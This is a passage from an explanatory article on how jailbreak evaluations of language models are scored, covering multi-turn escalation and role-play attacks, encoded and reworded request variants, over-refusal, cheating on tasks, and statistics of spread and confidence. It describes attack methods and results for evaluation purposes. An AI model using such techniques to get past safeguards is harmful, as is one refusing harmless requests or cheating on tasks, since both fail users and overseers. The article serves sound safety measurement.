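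*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* set out MLCommons' plan to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, with a more accurate judge, more attacks, several languages and public leaderboards. One MLCommons web page still lists version 0.5 as a draft release, but Maple and colleagues have since published version 1.0. It uses 264 requests instead of 1,200, covers 11 hazards instead of 12 and tests eight models instead of 39, and a group of models replaces the single judge. It still tests only single-turn attacks on open-weight models.

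The new judge was meant to improve on the old one, but the checks don't show an improvement. Its false positive rate was 37.9%, compared with 29.7% for the old judge, though the two checks used different responses. Because so much changed between the two versions, their average gaps aren't comparable.

### Why a gap is a poor score

Suppose model A's ASR is 2% in a single-turn test and 22% in a multi-turn test, while model B's is 40% and 50%. Model A's gap is twice as large (20 points versus 10), but model A is safer in both tests. Ranking the models by smallest gap would therefore wrongly rate model B as safer.

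This happened in the Cisco study. GPT-5.4 had a lower ASR than Nova Lite for both single-turn attacks (2.74% vs. 63.61%) and multi-turn attacks (24.68% vs. 28.87%), but its gap was +21.94 points and Nova Lite's was −34.74, which makes Nova Lite look far better by this measure.

Goel and colleagues' results by hazard show the same problem. Sexual content had the lowest safe rate of the 12 hazards, both without attacks (59.28%) and under attack (52.87%), so its drop of 6.41 points, the smallest of any hazard, is not evidence that models' defences were most robust there. Models already gave so many unacceptable responses to the plain requests that the attacks had less to add.

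Ratios don't solve this. Model A's rate rises elevenfold and model B's by a quarter, so a ratio makes the safer model look even worse. Ratios are also unstable when the single-turn rate is low, because one or two extra single-turn successes can halve them.

A tester should therefore publish both rates and use the gap only to decide what to investigate. A large gap in either direction means one test finds something the other misses, so Conley and Chang recommend a manual review when the gap exceeds 15 points. Someone choosing a model needs the rates themselves, especially the one for the kind of attack they expect.

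### What the extra turns contribute

A conversation gives the attacker more tries, more text for the model to process, and a chance to develop the request gradually. A test can separate these factors. *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of making the same requests: asking directly, repeating the request with small changes of wording after each refusal, and starting with safe topics before gradually moving to more sensitive ones. The second and third approaches produced conversations of similar length.

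| Target model | Asked directly | Repeated after refusals | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Compared with the direct request, repetition added only 2 to 6 points, while escalation added 39 to 62. This is good evidence that escalation does more than give the attacker extra tries, at least on these older models.

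The size of the effect is less certain. The escalation attack was a version of Foot-In-The-Door, whose measured success rate depends unusually heavily on the choice of judge. When Zhang and colleagues ran that attack on GPT-4o, its success rate was 86.8% with its usual judge and 17.6% when three judges had to agree. With a stricter judge, the measured advantage of escalation might therefore be much smaller.

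A successful multi-turn attack may not depend on all of its messages. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) removed the attacker's earliest messages from successful conversations and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation. They looked for the shortest remaining sequence that got about as far as the original attack. For one of the two attacks they studied, that sequence averaged 51% of the attacker's messages across 111 successful five-turn conversations.

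Successful two-turn conversations needed an average of 73% of their messages with one attack and 68% with the other. A two-turn conversation can need only half of its messages or all of them, so the final message alone was enough in 54% and 64% of cases, respectively. Many successes that a tester would record as multi-turn could therefore have been achieved with a single message.

Wei and colleagues point out that the attacker may still have needed the earlier turns to discover the message that worked. That makes the extra turns valuable to an attacker searching for a jailbreak, but less so to someone copying one that already works. The replays also used new responses from the model, so some attacks may have seemed, by luck, to need fewer turns than they did.

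A simpler check is to record the turn in which each conversation first succeeds. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* reports that in the scientific-consensus study, 6% of 540 conversations had succeeded by the first turn, 22% by the second and 26% by the third. The fourth and fifth turns together added about two percentage points. These conversations requested persuasive essays, and requests for dangerous technical help may follow a different pattern.

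In Owiredu-Ashley's much smaller test of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, three of the four jailbreaks succeeded in the first round. The fourth came in the second round, against GPT-5.2, and was the only one in which the attacker succeeded after a refusal. Counting all four as multi-turn successes would overstate how much the additional turns helped.

The first-turn rate is a useful single-turn result because the attacker, judge and requests are the same as in the rest of the test. But it isn't always a fair baseline, because an attacker who plans to escalate will open with something harmless. The first-turn rate may then be close to zero even if a direct request would often work.

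A large average gap may also come from one technique. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could make AI payment agents transfer money without permission, using the same categories of attack in single-turn and multi-turn versions. Across six categories, 10 of 36,637 single-turn attacks succeeded, compared with 130 of 34,913 multi-turn ones. But 112 of the 130 multi-turn successes were in one category, forged receipts. Without that category, there were 9 single-turn successes and 18 multi-turn ones, so the multi-turn success rate was about twice the single-turn rate instead of about 14 times. Payment agents are a special case, but the same thing could happen in any test that reports only one average.

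### Separating role-play from the number of turns

To measure the effect of role-play separately from the effect of extra turns, the tester needs all four combinations of the two. These invented results show why:

| | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| No role-play | 5% | 20% |
| Role-play | 15% | 45% |

Role-play adds 10 points in a single message and 25 in a conversation. Extra turns add 15 points without role-play and 30 with it. A study that compared only the plain single message with the role-play conversation would find a 40-point gap but could not show how much of it came from role-play and how much from the extra turns. Even with all four results, there is no single correct way to divide the gap, because each technique makes the other more effective.

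The Cisco study doesn't have all four combinations. Its role-play results come from conversations, where the average ASR was 29.89%. In the single-turn test, "Imposter AI", a form of impersonation, was the most successful technique, with an ASR of 37.50%. These figures don't show that personas work better in single messages, because the requests, the exact techniques and the units all differ.

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) isolated role-play more carefully by keeping every attack to one message. They divided each of four role-play prompts into a persona, a fictional scenario, and a closing set of tasks and rules. They then tested all eight combinations of these parts, from the plain request to the complete prompt, keeping the request and the wording of each included part the same. The models came from three families and included Llama 3.1-8B.

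They found that the effect of each part of the prompt depended on the others, so a part that did little alone could become influential when combined with them. A claim that role-play adds a certain number of points is therefore incomplete without a description of the rest of the prompt. This may also help explain why studies with different definitions of role-play disagree about how well it works.

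Chowdhury and colleagues took two other precautions that would improve most role-play tests. They counted refusals and harmful answers separately, because a model can stay in character without refusing or giving any real help. They also paired each harmful request with a harmless one with the same topic and form, and used the same prompts for both. If a model becomes unhelpful on the harmless version too, its low ASR may reflect confusion more than safety.

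Their experiment can't show whether a persona becomes more effective over several turns, and its results may not apply to larger models with stronger defences. The Cisco study covers newer commercial models but doesn't separate the effect of role-play from the effects of other differences between its two tests. For current frontier models, the evidence that role-play jailbreaks can succeed in conversations is therefore stronger than the evidence that role-play causes them to succeed.

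The missing test is not especially large. With 200 requests and five models, the four combinations would take 4,000 runs, plus repeated attempts. The tester would set the same limit on calls to the target model for each combination and could use the extra calls in the single-message versions for retries. The plain conversations should develop the request in the same way as the role-play ones, with only the persona and fiction removed. Otherwise, any difference between their results will again have more than one possible cause.

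## Combining results into one score per model

A test with several attack scenarios gives each model several attack success rates, but people choosing between models usually want a single score. Each way of combining the rates measures something different, and two reasonable methods can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### Four ways to combine scenarios

Suppose a tester tries the same 100 requests on each of two models, once with role-play and once with gradual escalation. Against model A, role-play succeeds on 40 requests and escalation succeeds on 10. Against model B, role-play succeeds on 25 and escalation succeeds on 20.

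A pooled rate divides all the successes by all the attempts, as Cisco's overall figures do, so a scenario with more attempts counts for more. An equal-weight average takes each scenario's rate and averages them, however many attempts each scenario had. Both are versions of one formula:

$$\text{score} = \sum_s w_s \times \text{ASR}_s$$

Here *w<sub>s</sub>* is the weight of scenario *s*, and the weights add up to 1. In a pooled rate, each scenario's weight is its share of all attempts. In an equal-weight average of two scenarios, each weight is one half.

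The worst-scenario score is the highest of the separate rates. A union score is the share of requests that at least one attack broke. Calculating it requires the result for every request, because the separate rates give only a range. On model A, the union is 40% if escalation broke only requests that role-play also broke, and 50% if no request was broken by both. On model B, it could be from 25% to 45%.

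| Score | Question it answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 80% of attempts are role-play | How often do attacks succeed in this mix? | 34% | 24% |
| Pooled, 20% of attempts are role-play | The same, for a different mix | 16% | 21% |
| Equal-weight average | How often do attacks succeed if every scenario matters equally? | 25% | 22.5% |
| Worst scenario | How well does an attacker do with the single best scenario? | 40% | 25% |
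| Union | How many requests can an attacker get answered by trying everything? | 40–50% | 25–45% |

The worst-scenario and union scores can only stay the same or rise as the tester adds scenarios. A model tested on ten scenarios will tend to look worse on either score than one tested on three, so models can be compared on these scores only if they are all tested on the same scenarios. An average can rise or fall as scenarios are added, and adding an attack that never works lowers it for every model.

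### How the mix of attacks can reverse a ranking

The models' ranking differs between the first two rows of the table only because the share of role-play attempts differs. If role-play makes up 80% of attempts, model A's pooled rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%, or 34%, and model B's is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 20%, or 24%. If role-play makes up only 20%, A's rate is 16% and B's is 21%. The two rates are equal when role-play makes up 40% of attempts, and above that share A looks more vulnerable.

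Often nobody chooses that share on purpose. It may depend on how many role-play prompts the tester happened to find or, if each message counts as a case, on how long the conversations ran.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) has a reversal of this kind hidden in its results. The researchers tried two families of attack on the same 100 HarmBench requests. They tested nine versions of the first, which rewords the request under different framings, and 36 versions of the second, which disguises the request in a code. The two combined scores below are calculated from their published rates.

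| Average attack success rate | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded requests (9 versions) | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| Encoded requests (36 versions) | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Pooled over all 45 versions | 20.7% | 16.0% |
| Equal weight for each family | 27.8% | 29.3% |

Mistral looks almost five points more vulnerable than Qwen in the pooled rate, mostly because the encoding attack has more versions to try, so encoded requests make up 80% of the tests. With equal weights, Qwen looks slightly more vulnerable, but a difference of 1.5 points on 100 requests is close to a tie and doesn't prove that Qwen is the weaker model.

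Publishing the rate for each scenario lets readers who expect a different mix of attacks recalculate the score. Stating the mix at which the ranking changes also helps. For example, "Model A is more vulnerable if role-play makes up over 40% of attacks" is more useful than either model's pooled rate.

### The best version, the average version and all of them

The same choice arises within a single scenario, since most attacks come in many versions. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal object that papers often report one version, usually the most successful, as if it represented the whole family. They propose two measures to publish beside it. The Variant Sensitivity Measure, or VSM, expresses how far the best version is above the average one:

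$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

It is zero if all versions do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the union score applied to versions of an attack:

$$\text{Union Coverage} = \frac{\text{requests that at least one version broke}}{\text{requests tested}}$$

For the reworded requests on Mistral-7B, the nine versions combined three framings, one of them role-play, with three attack lengths. The best version broke 69% of the requests and the mean across versions was 39.7%, so the VSM is (69 − 39.7) / 69, or 0.425. All nine versions together broke 88%, so reporting only the best version would have left out 19 requests.

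The VSM depends heavily on which versions the tester includes, and adding versions that were unlikely to work could make any attack look erratic. The short versions of this attack were much weaker than the long ones, and an attacker who could use a long version would have little reason to choose a short one. Among the three longest versions, the mean is 59% and the VSM falls to about 0.14.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal also imagine two attacks whose best versions score 80% and 50%, with VSMs of 0.8 and 0.2. Rearranging the formula gives means of 16% and 40%, so the attack with the stronger best version is weaker on average. An attacker choosing a version at random would do better with the second attack, but once the best version of the first is public, its 80% is the rate defenders should worry about.

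They think the strongest objection to their proposal is that the best rate is the right one to report, because it represents what an attacker can really do. They answer that an attacker can do more by using several versions, each of which may break different requests. This is a good argument for publishing the union, but a weaker one for publishing the VSM, which measures how typical the best result is and not how many requests are at risk.

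The union has its own problem, which is that it gives the attacker more tries. The three longest versions broke 53%, 55% and 69% of the requests on Mistral-7B, and together they account for the full 88%. If success with one framing were unrelated to success with another, the three would be expected to break

$$1 - (0.47 \times 0.45 \times 0.31) \approx 0.93$$

or 93%. The real figure is a little lower, so the framings tended to break the same requests. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal conclude that the framings complement each other, but running the best one three times might have raised its 69% by as much. A tester who wants to show that variety helps should compare the union with the same number of repeated attempts using the best version.

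Counting a request as broken if any version of an attack succeeds can make a model appear less safe. The best version of the encoding attack broke only 17% of requests on Llama 3.1-8B, while the 36 versions together broke 43%. False alarms by the judge could add up over so many versions, but 24 of them produced no successes in 2,400 responses, so frequent false alarms are an unlikely explanation. The study covers only two attack families and three small open-weight models, partly because running every version on commercial models would be expensive.

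### Averages taken across models

Some reports average the scores of several models to describe a whole industry or a type of model, but the average depends on which models are included. In December 2026, the evaluation company Arena published a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models working as agents. According to the Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026), Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real users' conversations and ran each one five times on every model, in an environment cut off from the internet. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, with rates ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

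The average across all 15 models is 15%, but it would be about 13% without MiniMax. Arena plans to test closed models next. If it added five that complied in 2% of runs, the average would fall from 15% to about 12%. That drop could be reported as an improvement, although none of the original 15 models had become safer. The average also depends on how Arena combines the runs. If a request counts as broken when the model complies in any of the five runs, the average rises from 15% to 28.8%, and MiniMax's rate rises to 68.3%.

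An average across models can still show which subjects models tend to handle less safely. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025), responses about misinformation were safe 95.7% of the time on average, compared with 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. This gap is a reason to look closely at privacy in any model, although the prompts in that category may have been harder. The models' overall scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. A company whose product handles personal data would learn little from a model's overall score, because a model can do well on most subjects and badly on privacy.

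Relative grades depend on the choice of models too. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a good grade on its general safety test means that a system seems to present no more risk than a reference set of currently accessible models. If a later reference set were safer, a system giving the same answers could get a worse grade. The underlying rates are therefore better for tracking a model over time.

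### Scores that also reward harmless answers

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a dangerous one. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a process that has frozen a computer. Tests measure over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs such requests with unsafe ones, to show both when a model refuses harmless requests and when it answers unsafe ones.

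Some testers include over-refusal in the score. For example, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis launched its Artificial Analysis Safety Index on 1 December 2026, covering 56 models. The index combines five evaluations, four of them adapted from public ones: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. OR-Bench tests for over-refusal. The original *FORTRESS* (2025) tests safeguards against misuse that threatens national security or public safety, on the premise that a good safeguard blocks such misuse without making the model less useful. Artificial Analysis built the fifth evaluation, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques.

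Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. The index is a refusal-weighted mean, which counts refusing harmful requests more heavily because the harms it covers are so serious.

The size of that extra weight can change which model ranks higher. Suppose a cautious model refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 40% of harmless ones, while a balanced model gets 85% on both. With an ordinary weighted average that gives refusals 70% of the weight, the cautious model scores 81.3 (0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 40), below the balanced model's 85. If refusals get 80% of the weight, the cautious model scores 87.2 and ranks higher. A model that refused every request would be useless, but it would still score 70 under the first weighting and 80 under the second.

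A harmonic mean avoids that result. HiveTrace, which runs a leaderboard for filters, uses one to combine the share of harmful content a filter catches, *a*, with the share of safe content it lets through, *b*:

$$H = \frac{2ab}{a + b}$$

The weaker of the two results pulls this score down. The cautious model would get about 57, the balanced model 85, and the model that refused everything zero. Whether this score is better depends on the harm. For help with biological weapons, many people would accept a lot of over-refusal to gain a few points of protection, and an equally weighted harmonic mean would penalise that choice heavily.

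The index is deliberately narrow. It starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, including offensive cyberattacks, child abuse, self-harm, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, which depends on context. This makes it easier to mark a refusal as right or wrong, but the score does not measure how a model handles the excluded subjects.

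Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally with no safety classifiers around them. This difference is fair for the index's aim, which is to imitate how a motivated attacker would reach each model. But the index is a poor guide to which developer trained its model better, because a closed model's score may reflect filters as well as training. A company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filter should also expect the finished product to refuse more harmful requests than the model did in the test, and perhaps more harmless ones. The launch article has a separate chart for open-weight models, which is better for comparing them with each other.

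The total can be misleading for jailbreaks in particular. A developer could raise it by reducing over-refusal without making attacks any less successful, and two models with equal totals could differ greatly on AA-Safety-Adversarial. For judging resistance to attack, that evaluation and the refusal rate are better starting points than the total.

### Weighting by severity

Every score so far treats one broken request like any other. A tester can instead give more weight to requests whose answers could do more damage:

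$$\text{severity-weighted ASR} = \frac{\text{total severity of the requests broken}}{\text{total severity of the requests tested}}$$

Suppose a test has 80 minor requests and 20 severe ones. Attacks succeed on 16 minor requests and 1 severe request against model C, and on 4 minor and 5 severe requests against model D. If all requests count equally, the attack success rate is 17% for C and 9% for D. If a severe request counts ten times as much as a minor one, C's rate falls to 9.3% and D's rises to 19.3%. D has the higher rate whenever a severe request counts more than three times as much as a minor one.

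Most people would agree that D's failures are more worrying, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether help with a nerve agent is three, ten or a thousand times as bad as help with a phishing email. A tester who can't defend a particular ratio should publish the rates for minor and severe requests separately.

The industry has begun developing severity ratings for individual jailbreaks, though not for models. Anthropic published an early draft of a severity framework when it redeployed Claude Fable 5. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the draft is explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to grade software flaws, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to write it. The Frontier Model Forum followed in November 2026 with a proposal to rate capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.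 Ferreira reports that this proposal is also modelled on CVSS.

An existing formula shows how such a rating can work. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a jailbreak out of 10. The share of AI companies whose models it affects has a weight of 25%, the share of models 15%, the share of harmful subjects it can be adapted to 30%, and the fidelity of the responses 30%. In its worked example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and has an average fidelity of 80%:

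$$10 \times (0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.15 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.667 + 0.3 \times 0.8) = 6.95$$

None of the four terms measures how much damage the answers could do. A trick that worked on every company's models but produced only mildly harmful text could outscore one that obtained weapons instructions from a single model. The Forum's capability gain criterion comes closer to measuring harm.

These ratings help a security team decide which jailbreak to fix first, but they don't convert easily into weights for a model's score. A rating of 8 doesn't necessarily mean twice the harm of a 4, so averaging the ratings may be meaningless. Scope and ease of deployment also overlap with the attack success rate, so multiplying the ratings by that rate would partly count the same thing twice. A tester who wants severity weights should therefore base them on harm alone.

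Who assigns the rating also matters. Adam Gleave and co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outsiders who report jailbreaks but dispute their severity. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies, so this is one side's account. Still, developers have an obvious interest in a low rating, and testers in a high one. A published scale, fixed before the test, would give both less room to sway the rating.

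### Choosing a score for a buyer, a developer or a regulator

A company buying a model for a product should usually start with a weighted average based on the attacks and subjects it expects. A shop's customer-service assistant, for example, will get many role-play attempts from bored users and probably few attacks from patient experts. The buyer also needs the over-refusal rate, preferably as a separate figure, because only the buyer knows how bad a lost customer is compared with a harmful answer. An average can hide a high attack success rate in one scenario, so it makes sense to also set a maximum rate for each scenario and reject any model that exceeds it.

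Developers need more detail than a single score can give. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal recommend using the union to decide what to fix, because it identifies every request that some attack broke. It is less useful for tracking progress, since an attack that works half as often on a new release may still break just as many requests at least once. Conley and Chang suggest that developers publish the rate for each family of attacks with every release, and hold back a release that gets worse on any of the three most troublesome attack procedures or content types. That rule would catch a new weakness to role-play even if better results elsewhere had improved the average.

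A regulator is likely to care most about rare but very serious harm. An average is unsuitable for this because good results on profanity shouldn't compensate for helping with biological weapons. The worst-scenario rate or the union within each severe category is more suitable, provided the regulator fixes the list of attacks and the number of attempts. Gray Swan's tracker reports such categories separately. It lists Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse, along with 8.0% for cheating on ordinary tasks. The average of the three, 6.6%, wouldn't measure anything, because the first two are chances that an attack succeeds and the third is the share of runs in which the model cheated.

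The regulator also has to consider the most vulnerable model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker who wants dangerous help can try several companies' models and use whichever one complies. If an attack fails on nine models but works on an equally capable tenth, the average success rate looks low, but the attacker still gets the answer.

A single score may not be enough even for one of these readers. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) calls the safety of frontier models "inherently multidimensional", because its results changed with the language, the type of input and the method of evaluation. A buyer whose customers write in Hindi could choose sensible weights for every attack scenario and still pick the wrong model if all the tests were in English.

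## Measuring the spread of scores and allowing for chance

Jailbreak results can differ between models on one test, between attack scenarios on one model, or between repeated runs of the same test on the same model.

Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack, succeeded 25% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 79.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, a spread between models. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, success rates ranged from 1% to 79.5% depending on the attack, a spread between scenarios if each attack counts as a scenario.

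In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests 20 times each to four small open-weight models, with no attack and with different settings for randomness. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got at least two different verdicts (refusal, partial help or full help). This randomness makes models and scenarios look more different than they are, so a tester has to allow for it before interpreting the other two spreads.

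### Five measures of spread

The range is the highest score minus the lowest. It is easy to understand, but it depends on only two scores and tends to grow as the tester adds models.

The standard deviation uses every score. For *n* scores *x<sub>i</sub>* with mean *x̄*, it is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}{n-1}}$$

and its square is the variance. Squaring the distances gives extreme scores a lot of influence, so one or two very vulnerable models can produce most of the result.

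The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the scores. Extreme scores barely affect it, so it describes typical models well but the most dangerous ones poorly.

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, compares every score with every other:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

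It is 0 if all the scores are equal and approaches 1 if one model out of many accounts for all the successes.

All five measures can mislead when scores are near 0% or 100%, because the scores have little room to differ. If five models have an average ASR of 2%, none can be above 10% and their standard deviation can't exceed 4.5 points. A small standard deviation may therefore mean only that the attacks were too weak to separate the models.

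The coefficient of variation and the Gini index have the opposite problem near 0%, because they divide by the mean and a few extra successes can change them greatly. They also depend on whether the tester counts successes or failures. Across Xu and colleagues' 13 attacks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same standard deviation (22.0 and 22.6 points) and range (78.5 and 78 points). But Claude's average ASR is 23% and DeepSeek's is 62%, so their coefficients of variation are 0.95 and 0.37. If the tester counts failed attacks instead, the coefficients become 0.29 and 0.59, and DeepSeek looks like the more uneven model. The Variant Sensitivity Measure has a similar weakness because it divides by the best version's ASR.

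It is usually best to report the standard deviation in percentage points with the mean beside it, and to publish the separate scores.

### The spread of Cisco's 15 scores

Conley and Chang reported these multi-turn attack success rates (ASRs) for 15 closed models: 88.30%, 73.35%, 43.47%, 30.85%, 28.87%, 24.68%, 23.50%, 16.20%, 13.53%, 13.36%, 12.97%, 12.61%, 12.18%, 11.16% and 7.89%. The mean is 27.5% and the median is 16.2%. Ten of the 15 models are below the mean, so the median is a better guide to a typical model.

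| Measure | All 15 models | Without the top two | All 15, counting failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 80.4 points | 35.6 points | 80.4 points |
| Standard deviation | 23.8 points | 10.3 points | 23.8 points |
| Interquartile range | 17.1 points | 12.1 points | 17.1 points |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Gini index | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and Gemini 3 Pro account for 73% of the squared distances from the mean, and removing them cuts the standard deviation by more than half. The interquartile range would stay at 17.1 points even if Grok had failed every time. (Software packages calculate quartiles in slightly different ways, and another common method gives 18.2.)

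These figures depend on which models Cisco chose. Five of the 15 are Claude models, and two are the same Grok model with different settings.

### How concentrated an attack's successes are

Xu and colleagues propose the Concentration Index per Attack, or CIPA, to show whether an attack works on many models or only a few. They based it on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure whether a few companies dominate a market. To calculate it for N models, the tester divides the attack's success rate on each model by the sum of its rates on all of them. This gives each model a share, *q*, and CIPA is the sum of the squared shares:

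$$\text{CIPA} = q_1^2 + q_2^2 + \dots + q_N^2$$

For example, an attack that succeeds 60%, 30% and 10% of the time on three models has a CIPA of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.46. CIPA ranges from 1/N, for an attack that works equally well on all N models, to 1, for an attack that works on only one. Under the formula, a higher CIPA always means more concentrated success, although a caption in the paper reverses this.

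The 13 attacks scored between 0.11 and 0.16, and the minimum possible score for ten models is 0.10. Three attacks share the highest score, including LLM-Adaptive and BON. LLM-Adaptive succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% of the time on the other four. BON, which makes many small changes to a request's text, succeeded between 3.5% and 42.5% of the time across the models, with an average of 18%. CIPA gives these two attacks the same score because it ignores the overall level of success. An attack that succeeded 1% of the time on every model would get the best possible score for generality.

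Xu and colleagues list LLM-Adaptive among the attacks with a high average ASR and a low CIPA, but no attack in their table has a higher CIPA. The index seems to obscure the most important fact about this attack, that four of the ten models resisted it almost completely.

CIPA is really the coefficient of variation in another form. If the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by N instead of N − 1, then

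$$\text{CIPA} = \frac{1 + \text{CV}^2}{N}$$

so it shares that measure's problems near 0% and also depends on the number of models. Cisco's 15 scores give a CIPA of 0.11, the same as ActorBreaker's on ten models, though Cisco's scores are far more uneven. Readers should compare CIPA values only between attacks tested on the same models, and with the average ASR beside them.

Xu and colleagues also measure an attack's "stability" with a standard deviation over ten tries, where lower means more stable. But the standard deviation is zero whether an attack always works or always fails, and 0.30 whether it succeeds once in ten tries or nine times. BON and ActorBreaker have almost the same average stability score (0.16 and 0.15), though ActorBreaker succeeded more than three times as often across the ten models.

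### How far chance can move one score

A test uses a limited number of requests, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different ASR. A 95% confidence interval shows how large that difference could be. If testers repeated the whole process many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. For an ASR of *p* from *N* independent cases, the usual interval is *p* plus or minus the half-width:

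$$\text{half-width} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

Conley and Chang use this formula. Their 6,986 multi-turn attacks average about 466 per model, so a model with an ASR of 12% has a half-width of 3.0 points and an interval from about 9% to 15%. Halving the half-width would take four times as many attacks.

The formula relies on an approximation that fails for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. *Position* (2025) advises against it for fewer than a few hundred data points. In Cisco's breakdown by model and type of content, most cells contain only five attacks. If none of the five succeeds, the formula gives a half-width of zero, as if the tester were certain that the model never fails. The Wilson interval avoids this:

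$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{N}} \qquad \text{with } z = 1.96$$

When none of five attacks succeeds, the confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0% to 43%. Conley and Chang rightly tell readers not to treat these cells as precise.

Neither interval covers mistakes by the judge, a biased choice of prompts or a change in the model between runs.

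### Attacks in the same conversation

Both formulas assume that the cases are independent. In Cisco's test, conversations averaged about 4.8 attacks each, and a model that has just complied with one attack may well comply again. Results from the same conversation therefore contain less information than the same number of results from separate conversations.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to correct the standard error when a test contains groups of related questions, called clusters. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the correction made the standard error 3.05 times as large. The increase was 1.88 times on a maths test that repeats each question in several languages, and only 1.10 times on another reading test.

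If every cluster has *m* cases and the correlation between two cases in the same cluster is *ρ*, the correction reduces to a single number called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The design effect multiplies the variance, and its square root multiplies the half-width. A *ρ* of 0 means the cases are unrelated, and a *ρ* of 1 means all the cases in a conversation have the same result. Conley and Chang don't report *ρ*. If it were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 3.8 × 0.5, or 2.9. The 466 attacks would give only as much information as about 161 independent ones, and the half-width at 12% would grow from 3.0 to 5.0 points.

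This makes a big difference to Cisco's eight lowest scores, which run from 7.89% to 16.20% and have a variance of 5.6 squared points. If all eight models had the same true rate, chance alone would produce a variance of about 2.35 without clustering, and a variance of 5.6 or more would occur only about 2% of the time. With a design effect of 2.9, the expected variance is 6.8, which is more than the observed 5.6. Chance could account for all of the observed variance if *ρ* were about 0.36 or higher.

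The order of these eight models may therefore be due to chance. This evidence gives a buyer no good reason to prefer the model at 11.16% to the one at 13.53%.

Chance can't explain the gap between the top two models and the rest. Gemini 3 Pro is 29.9 points above the next model, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on, and the half-width for that difference is about 10 points with the same design effect. Across all 15 models, chance accounts for less than 2% of the variance.

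A tester who has the full results doesn't need to guess *ρ*, because Miller's method calculates the error directly from them. It is simpler to give each conversation or request one verdict and treat that verdict as one observation. With only about 97 conversations per model, even the corrected intervals would be rough.

### What repeated runs can and can't fix

Miller divides the variance of a score into two parts. One comes from the choice of questions and the other from the model's varying answers to the same question. Repeating each question reduces only the second part.

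In Miller's example, questions vary evenly in difficulty from impossible to certain. Asking each one *K* times instead of once changes the variance by a factor of

$$\frac{1 + 2/K}{3}$$

Averaging two answers per question cuts the variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Reducing it further requires more questions. For a jailbreak test, this means averaging the verdicts on repeated attempts at each request. Counting a request as broken if any attempt succeeds would measure a different quantity.

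Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, warns that a common mistake is to run the same test several times and report the standard deviation of the scores, which misses the error from the choice of requests. A model with no randomness would get the same score every time, but could still do much better or worse on another equally good set of requests.

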